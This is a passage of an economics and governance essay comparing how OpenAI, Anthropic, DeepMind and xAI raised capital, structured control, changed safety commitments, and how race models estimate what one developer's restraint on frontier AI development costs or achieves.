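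Raising money from outside investors also limits how a foundation can use its control of a company. The foundation can give away its own dividends at no cost to the other shareholders. But if Novo Nordisk gave up $100 million of profit by selling a drug more cheaply, the foundation would bear about $28 million of the cost and the other shareholders $72 million. Investors who expect such decisions will pay less for new shares, so the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum.

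## What OpenAI and Anthropic did when they needed capital

A nonprofit that suddenly needs billions of dollars has no shares to sell, so it has to find donors, borrow or change its legal form. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and needed billions within four years. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, was a company from the start and could always sell shares. Both train large AI models, which takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, and both promised to serve humanity as well as their investors. We can compare how much money each needed, who supplied it, what the suppliers wanted and which promises each kept.

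### OpenAI

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several others announced OpenAI in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges. They chose a nonprofit so that the need for a financial return would not influence the research. Donors actually gave about $130 million, and by 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year.

In 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, created a for-profit subsidiary that its board controlled, and limited what investors could earn from it. Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could get back at most 100 times that, or $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

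| Year | Capital | Main suppliers | What the suppliers got or asked for | Effect on the mission constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1 billion pledged, about $130 million given | Donors | No financial return | OpenAI is purely a nonprofit |
| 2019 | $1 billion | Microsoft | Capped returns, and the exclusive right to supply cloud computing | Profit allowed up to a cap |
| 2023 | About $10 billion | Microsoft | A share of profits and use of OpenAI's models | None on paper |
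| 2024 | $6.6 billion | Thrive Capital and others | The right to ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years | OpenAI plans to end the nonprofit's control |
| 2025 | Up to $40 billion | SoftBank and others | SoftBank could invest much less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year | Cap dropped, nonprofit's control kept |
| 2026 | $110 billion | Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank | Amazon holds back $35 billion of its $50 billion until OpenAI meets certain conditions | No change announced with the deal |

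The board's control had its hardest test in November 2023, when four of the six directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to dismiss him, and no investor had a vote. But employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who left. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

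A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not worries about safety or finances. If so, the episode is weak evidence of how the board would have chosen between the mission and profit. It does show that directors with full legal control can still be unable to overrule the staff and the main supplier of compute, since the company would be worth little without them.

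A year later OpenAI announced that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It planned to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The recapitalization of October 2025 gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26 percent of the new company and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft got about 27 percent, and employees and other investors got the rest. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security.

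Investors had made their money conditional on a restructuring, and OpenAI removed its cap on their returns. The nonprofit apparently kept control because two state officials cared about it, and so because of charity law rather than anything in the market.

Losing the cap hurts the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, the case for which OpenAI designed the cap, but helps it in more ordinary cases. Suppose the old caps would have limited investors and employees to $500 billion in total, and the company eventually pays out $2 trillion. The nonprofit would have received $1.5 trillion under the caps, but with 26 percent of the shares it gets $520 billion. If the company pays out only $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps and now gets $104 billion. The example leaves out a warrant that gives the nonprofit more shares if the price rises more than tenfold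 over 15 years.

OpenAI's sales fall far short of its costs. Its 2025 accounts, which a journalist made public, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The operating loss was about 160 times the total donors had ever given OpenAI. Nearly half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which was both OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and one of its largest shareholders.

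Musk, who had left the board in 2018, sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in 2026 but has not undone the recapitalization. In June 2026 a critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement. Stock market investors would then be demanding what SoftBank demanded in 2025. Axios expected OpenAI to publish its listing documents before Anthropic sold any shares (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), but Anthropic reached the stock market first.

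### Anthropic's trust and its safety policy

Anthropic's first backers put in about $700 million in 2021 and 2022. The largest was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which soon went bankrupt. FTX's administrators sold its roughly 8 percent stake in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Amazon and Google then became the main suppliers of capital. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, part of which depends on Anthropic meeting milestones. Both companies also rent Anthropic the chips it uses to train and run its models, and Google sells competing models.

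Because Anthropic was already a company, it never had to choose between its legal form and growth. Its founders tried to add a constraint that would hold as it took on more investors. In 2023 they set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that, as a failsafe for investors, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow over time. The paper adds that Anthropic regarded the trust as a "modest experiment".

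The trust gained the right to fill four of the seven board seats in February 2026. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that one of the four was still empty in October, after a director resigned in May. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust agreement was not public at the time, so outsiders could not check what else bound the trustees.

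Anthropic's other constraint is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, published in September 2023, committed the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards had not kept up. Anthropic could have lost a great deal of business by keeping that promise, whereas its charter only requires directors to balance several interests.

Anthropic has loosened the policy since then. In October 2024 it made the policy more flexible, citing what it had learned in the first year. In May 2025, shortly before releasing its first model under stricter safeguards, it narrowed those safeguards so that they no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the model. In version 3, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development even if competitors continued. It would delay development only if it believed it was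 leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone.

Kaplan argued that a developer that stops loses its place and others build the technology anyway, which is a version of the selection argument. He may be right, but outsiders can't tell much from this explanation, because a company that had stopped caring would offer the same one. Anthropic also raised $30 billion that month, but nobody has produced evidence that investors asked for the change, which the company attributed to its rivals and the lack of regulation.

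The new position carried over into the stock market listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the listing documents, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow the development of the most advanced models only if the whole industry does. He also reports that Anthropic's central business plan is to use its AI to improve its AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this would expect to lose its market if it gave up that research, however risky the research looked.

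### Selling shares without selling votes

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and went public on November 19. The offering brought it about $91.6 billion, and seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale, according to Anthropic (2026). Together, the offering and the private sale brought in about 900 times what donors gave OpenAI.

Anthropic needed the money for compute it had already promised to buy, not to cover losses. Mowshowitz calculates that before the offering it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the compute commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months. That is slightly more than Anthropic's current annual sales, since it reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate.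 If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would have to find money for its other costs elsewhere.

Five of the seven companies in the private sale already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Google's purchase of about $10 billion used up half of the remaining $20 billion it had agreed to provide if Anthropic met certain conditions. AMD's $2.5 billion came out of a similar promise. Anthropic got the cash earlier and without having to meet the conditions.

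The suppliers got a claim on profits but no vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes the company's structure as "novel" and the holders of its nonvoting shares as "primarily strategic business partners".

| Class of share | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote |
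| N | Mostly suppliers and cloud companies, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None on general matters |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 percent. Both companies supply Anthropic and one competes with it, and their shares give them a large claim on its profits but almost no say in its decisions. Their influence comes from contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which deliveries unlock payments and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

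The founders' single share works like the high-vote shares of the Danish foundations. Anthropic can sell any amount of ordinary stock without weakening the founders' voting majority, so a hostile takeover is impossible while the share remains in force. Unless most of the founders agree on how to vote the share, its votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

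The trust's majority on the board is weaker than it looks. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust elects three directors by itself and the shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control has to consent to the appointment and to any removal. If the trustees want a dangerous model withdrawn and the founders do not, the trustees can replace their own three directors with firmer ones, but they can't remove the seventh without the committee's consent. If that director sides with the founders, the trustees lose by four votes to three. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust.

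In 2023, OpenAI's directors' legal power did not help them against the staff. Anthropic's arrangement gives founders and staff a formal way to prevail over its trust, which might make a similar crisis less chaotic but also makes the trust less likely to win.

### How much the structure binds

Public benefit status changes what directors may do. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by Ortutay, gives the 2022 sale of Twitter as an example. Musk's offer was so far above advisers' valuation of the company that the directors had a duty to accept it, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed doubts about him against the price.

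The status allows such a choice but doesn't require it. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people affected by the company and its stated purpose, but nobody has specified how much weight each should get. Experts told Ortutay that this gives the company wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. Gadinis also notes that the trustees can't make everyday decisions and would have to go to the effort of removing directors to enforce their view. He expects the publicity from a stock market listing to be about as strong a check as the trust.

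Bhaskar Chakravorti complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Such filings exist partly to warn people who might buy the shares, as the law requires. Mowshowitz makes a more telling criticism. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of its technology and its own willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the wish to please investors was already affecting how Anthropic described its mission, though not necessarily how it pursued it.

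Anthropic did warn investors that its mission could cost them money. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company said its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic also pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have committed to give away 80 percent of their wealth. These gifts would be worth a great deal, but the owners would pay for them, not the business. Giving away shares would not make Anthropic's models slower, later or more expensive, whereas a pause would do at least one of these.

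Axios suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the stock because of Anthropic's benefit status, but the sale showed no obvious sign of this. Two days before trading began, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares to the public at $70 to $78 each. It sold 980 million at $83, before the underwriters used their option to buy more. Investors might have paid still more for an ordinary company, but a discount too small to notice would not limit Anthropic's access to capital much. A harder period may come later. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes a scenario in which OpenAI releases a stronger model and analysts blame Anthropic for being too careful. The founders' votes protect them from being dismissed over it, but not from a falling share price, which would make new capital and employees' pay more expensive.

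### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind, a London laboratory, got its capital by selling itself to Google in 2014. Google agreed that the military would not use DeepMind's technology. DeepMind's founders then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind had little to bargain with. In 2019 it lost £477 million, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Google merged the laboratory with its own AI researchers in 2023 and dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons in 2025.

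Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation. It had dropped that status by May 2024, the month it announced a $6 billion funding round, but the change went largely unnoticed until news organizations reported it in August 2025. By then Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its mission. xAI gave no public reason for the change, and the timing does not prove that investors asked for it. More importantly, the change was easy to make, because no charity was involved that would have required an attorney general's approval, and no trust could block it.

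### What refusals have cost

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented case of a developer turning down business. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

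Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, about as much as the company took in every 26 hours in the third quarter. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The larger risk to Anthropic is losing other customers. It warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and said that customers might delay or drop purchases. Its third-quarter revenue was nevertheless more than twelve times as high as a year earlier. The dispute's effect on that growth is unknown, since it may have put off some customers and attracted others.

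Anthropic also lost revenue in 2025 when it stopped selling to companies under Chinese ownership. Amodei later said this had cost several hundred million dollars, a large sum for a company whose revenue was then at most about $1.4 billion a quarter. In 2022 Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, but kept it for research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and had an estimated 100 million users within two months, while Claude came out the following March. Anthropic may have lost the consumer market because of the delay, though it has since built a very large business selling to companies. OpenAI lost almost nothing from its best-known delay, the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, because it had no product to sell.

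So far, developers have survived every refusal on record, but they refused while investors were eager to fund almost any developer at the frontier. We cannot tell from these episodes what either company would refuse if it were short of cash and its rivals were not. The sample is also only four companies, the oldest founded in 2010, and none of their structures has yet been tested by a long slump. Most of what we know about motives comes from the companies themselves, and some of the refusals had other advantages. Cutting off Chinese customers suited the policy that Anthropic was urging on Washington, and the reputation for caution it gained may help it sell its models to banks and hospitals.

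## Whether an AI developer can bear costs its rivals avoid

Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms and kept growing, but refusing one customer doesn't slow a developer's research. Spending time or computing power on safety might slow it, and a rival could then have the better model sooner.

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition erodes restraint, because companies that hand more decisions to AI systems will outcompete those that keep people in charge. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks instead that a careful developer can prosper and pull its rivals up to its standards. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described a collective action problem in 2019. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) restates their argument, when one company cuts safety testing to release sooner, the others come under pressure to match it, so all of them invest less in safety than they would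 like and keep roughly the same relative positions. If so, no developer would lose its position under a rule that bound them all.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

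A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1.

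| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous here. More information does too, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

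In the model, when every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the degree to which teams mind a rival winning, so with no lead it takes no precautions. A lead therefore lets a team take precautions much as economic rent lets a firm pursue a mission.

No team in the model ever runs out of money, so the model is about teams that change their behavior. Each team also chooses only once and sells nothing before the finish.

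### Rivals that can respond

Real developers release an AI model every few months and watch one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two profit-maximizing firms that can speed up or slow down development at any time. In their model, safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

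If racing carries a low risk of disaster, the firms race. If the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace without any law. At intermediate risks, either outcome is possible. Suppose that racing would make both firms' profits grow by 4 percent a year and that safety knowledge advances half as fast as firms that race. Keeping pace with safety knowledge would then reduce growth by 2 percentage points, so both firms would do better at that pace if racing carried a disaster risk of more than about 2 percent a year. The risk might need to be higher to keep them there, since either firm might still gain by pulling ahead while the other held back.

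Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite about information, but the teams in their model set their safety level once and can't react to one another afterwards. Developers can, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide to an industry that keeps its newest models private for months. However, firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can't choose how much to spend on safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, also takes the speed of safety research as given.

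A third model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), estimates what one developer's restraint achieves if the others don't join. It assumes three labs that each put half their compute into research. In this scenario, which Gan doesn't present as a forecast, the labs get from AI that automates programming to AI that outdoes top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three keep to the research limit that is best for them together, this takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. If only one lab keeps to that limit, its rivals cut research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, and the chance falls only to 57 percent. One lab's restraint achieves 27 percent of what the common limit would.

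Racing labs go too fast in this model because each counts only a third of the danger it adds but gets the full benefit of its better odds of winning the market. How much the common rule lowers the risk depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is. If the chance of catastrophe under racing is 25 percent, the rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

Experiments suggest that people also react to rivals more than their attitude to risk would explain. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move in this game advances a player by one step and an unsafe one by one and a half. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and each unsafe move raises the player's chance of losing everything at the end. Participants'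 early choices, their opponents' choices and the fear of falling behind all drove unsafe moves. In the game, the risks fell on the players who took them, but in a real race a catastrophe could also hit careful developers.

### How far restraint sets a developer back

Suppose developers' effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows k-fold a year. A developer that diverts a share c of its effective compute from improving its models has as much left for that work as its rivals had −ln(1−c)/ln k years earlier.

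Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which makes k equal to 4. Anthropic spent 4.8 times as much on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 as a year before, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Some of that increase reflects the higher price of short-term capacity. Neither figure includes gains from better algorithms. If, over a year, better algorithms also tripled what each chip could do, k would be about 15.

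| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag from diverting 10% | Lag from diverting 30% | Lag from diverting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.8 months | 6.2 months | 12 months |
| 4-fold | 0.9 months | 3.1 months | 6.0 months |
| 4.8-fold | 0.8 months | 2.7 months | 5.3 months |
| 15-fold | 0.5 months | 1.6 months | 3.1 months |

A developer that stops research for three months falls up to three months behind, whatever the growth rate. Permanently diverting 29 percent of its compute would cause a three-month delay if growth is fourfold a year, and diverting 49 percent would do so if growth is fifteenfold. Faster growth therefore reduces the delay from a steady safety budget, both in absolute terms and relative to a pause.

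The pause may cause a delay shorter than the pause itself if new chips keep arriving while research stops. Gan's equations imply that a three-month pause at the start of the 18 months would delay the end by only 1.1 months, because the postponed research would run on more chips. A three-month pause near the end would cause a delay of nearly three months.

Whether a lag matters depends on how close a developer's rivals are. Claude's four-month delay may have lost Anthropic the consumer market, but if compute grows fourfold a year, spending 10 percent of it on safety delays a developer by less than a month. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how much compute a developer can divert. If the best of them were three months behind the leader, a leader that diverted more than 29 percent of its compute at that growth rate would be selling a model no better than one its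 customers could get without paying it.

In Gan's model, a lab's chance of winning the market falls from 33 to 32 percent if it is one month behind two equal rivals, to 29 percent at three months and to 17 percent at a year. Gan chose the strength of this effect to make the labs race as fast as the scenario required, rather than measuring it.

### When the lag grows

The formula gives a fixed lag, which is right only if the cautious developer can keep buying as much compute as its rivals. Suppose instead that developers pay for compute out of revenue, and that next quarter's revenue is proportional to the compute they put into their models this quarter. A developer that diverts 10 percent of its compute then earns 10 percent less, buys 10 percent less compute, and diverts a tenth of that. After a year it has 66 percent of its rivals' compute, and after two years 43 percent. If compute grows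 fourfold a year, the developer is 3.6 months behind after one year and 7.3 months behind after two, instead of a steady 0.9 months. This is selection through growth, but over a couple of years rather than decades.

Anthropic's recent results suggest that revenue follows model quality, though loosely. Its revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with its rivals' in practical use. Even so, the company took in $5.4 billion more in the third quarter than in the second. Customers apparently don't all leave when a rival pulls ahead, and fast-growing demand for AI offset some of the business lost from those who did.

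By Nolan's figures, Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it went public. That would cover about two years of operating costs at the third-quarter rate, so a few bad quarters would not stop it from buying chips.

Anthropic's compute contracts are the bigger danger. MarketWatch reports that $447.5 billion of its commitments fall due before the end of 2030, or about $105 billion a year, while its revenue is currently running at $68 billion a year. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. A developer that slowed down for safety would still owe the money. It can also lose sales, because chips that are running safety research can't serve customers at the same time.

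### Profits and patient investors

A developer with enough profit could avoid the lag altogether by buying extra compute for safety. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15 percent, down from 19 percent in the second. More than half of its costs this year have gone on compute and infrastructure. If half of the third quarter's $17.5 billion went on them, a safety budget equal to 10 percent of that spending would cost about $0.9 billion, or a third of the adjusted profit. A 30 percent budget would use up all of the profit.

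The adjusted figure overstates the company's profitability, though, because it leaves out the shares the company gives its staff, which are a real cost to its owners. By the standard measure, it made an operating loss of $567 million, and it has been profitable in only one of the last seven quarters. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. So the economic rents that might pay for restraint are mostly those investors expect in the future, and competition has already begun to reduce prices.

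Patient investors can cover the gap in the meantime. In Blume and Easley's model, a patient owner can outlast a more profitable rival, but only because the rival's owner takes more money out of the firm. Nearly all AI developers' investors are waiting for returns, and OpenAI's have kept funding it through large losses. Patience therefore keeps a cautious developer in business but gives it no advantage over its rivals.

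### Customers

Safety work that makes a model more reliable can pay for itself. A bank that uses AI to write code loses money when the code fails or the model leaks its data, so it has a strong reason to pay for a model that avoids both problems. It has much less reason to pay for a lower chance of catastrophe, because nearly all the harm would fall on other people and its own purchase would barely change the odds.

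Evidence that customers reward Anthropic's caution is thin. The investment firm InterCapital's page *Meet the father of Claude* puts Claude's share of business customers' AI coding at 42 to 54 percent, against about 21 percent for OpenAI. It credits the company's legal form, its trust and its published safety research with winning over regulated industries. But the simplest explanation for Claude's share is that it is good at coding, and the page gives no evidence that customers paid more for safety. *The State of AI* argues that talking about existential risk has set Anthropic apart at very little cost. A reputation built on warnings may not survive a six-month delay in releasing a model, or make such a delay worthwhile.

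### Researchers

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how a careful developer might change its rivals' behavior through hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

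Amodei gives no figures, and he has an obvious interest in his account being believed. The account is plausible for practices that are easy to copy. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Later that month Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined Anthropic in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each company to have an independent auditor or evaluator. The government was involved, so we can't tell how much Anthropic's example influenced the other companies. A rival has much less reason to copy a practice that would slow it down, since it could recruit the same people by copying the easier ones.

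Many researchers would like AI development to slow down. By late July, 1,134 people had signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026). The statement was open to employees of frontier AI companies, and 267 signed anonymously. By September it had more than 1,300 signatures. The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible, but they did not offer to accept lower pay at whichever company slowed down first.

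A pay cut would save little anyway. If pay were a quarter of a developer's costs and compute half, the developer could divert only 5 percent of its compute with the money saved by staff accepting 10 percent less. Reputation can also fade. The State of AI describes Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

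### Rules that bind rivals too

Anthropic's promises show which costs it thinks it can bear alone. It accepted outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said that limiting the rate of progress needed coordination across the industry and then between governments. He believes an extra year or two for research on controlling AI could greatly reduce the danger. By Gan's odds, a lab that took an extra year alone would roughly halve its chance of winning the market.

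The White House accord doesn't solve this, because it has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, the labs race as before. Audits that led every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 would, in that model, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, and the labs would offset part of the gain by putting more of their remaining compute into research. Amodei's November essay goes further and proposes legislation with a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

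Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Other critics warn that government limits would mainly protect the leading companies' rents. They may be right, and those rents could pay for safety. But nothing would oblige the companies to spend them that way, and newcomers with higher standards might never enter the market.

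Agreements between competitors can also break antitrust law. Even under a lawful agreement, each developer would be tempted to cheat, because secretly speeding up while the others comply would improve its odds as much as speeding up in an open race. Inspectors inside the companies could make cheating harder. This may be the most valuable effect of Anthropic's promise to admit them, the only seemingly burdensome promise it was willing to make alone. But inspectors would have no access to developers in countries that had not signed the agreement. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports to China while seeking an agreement with it, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead.
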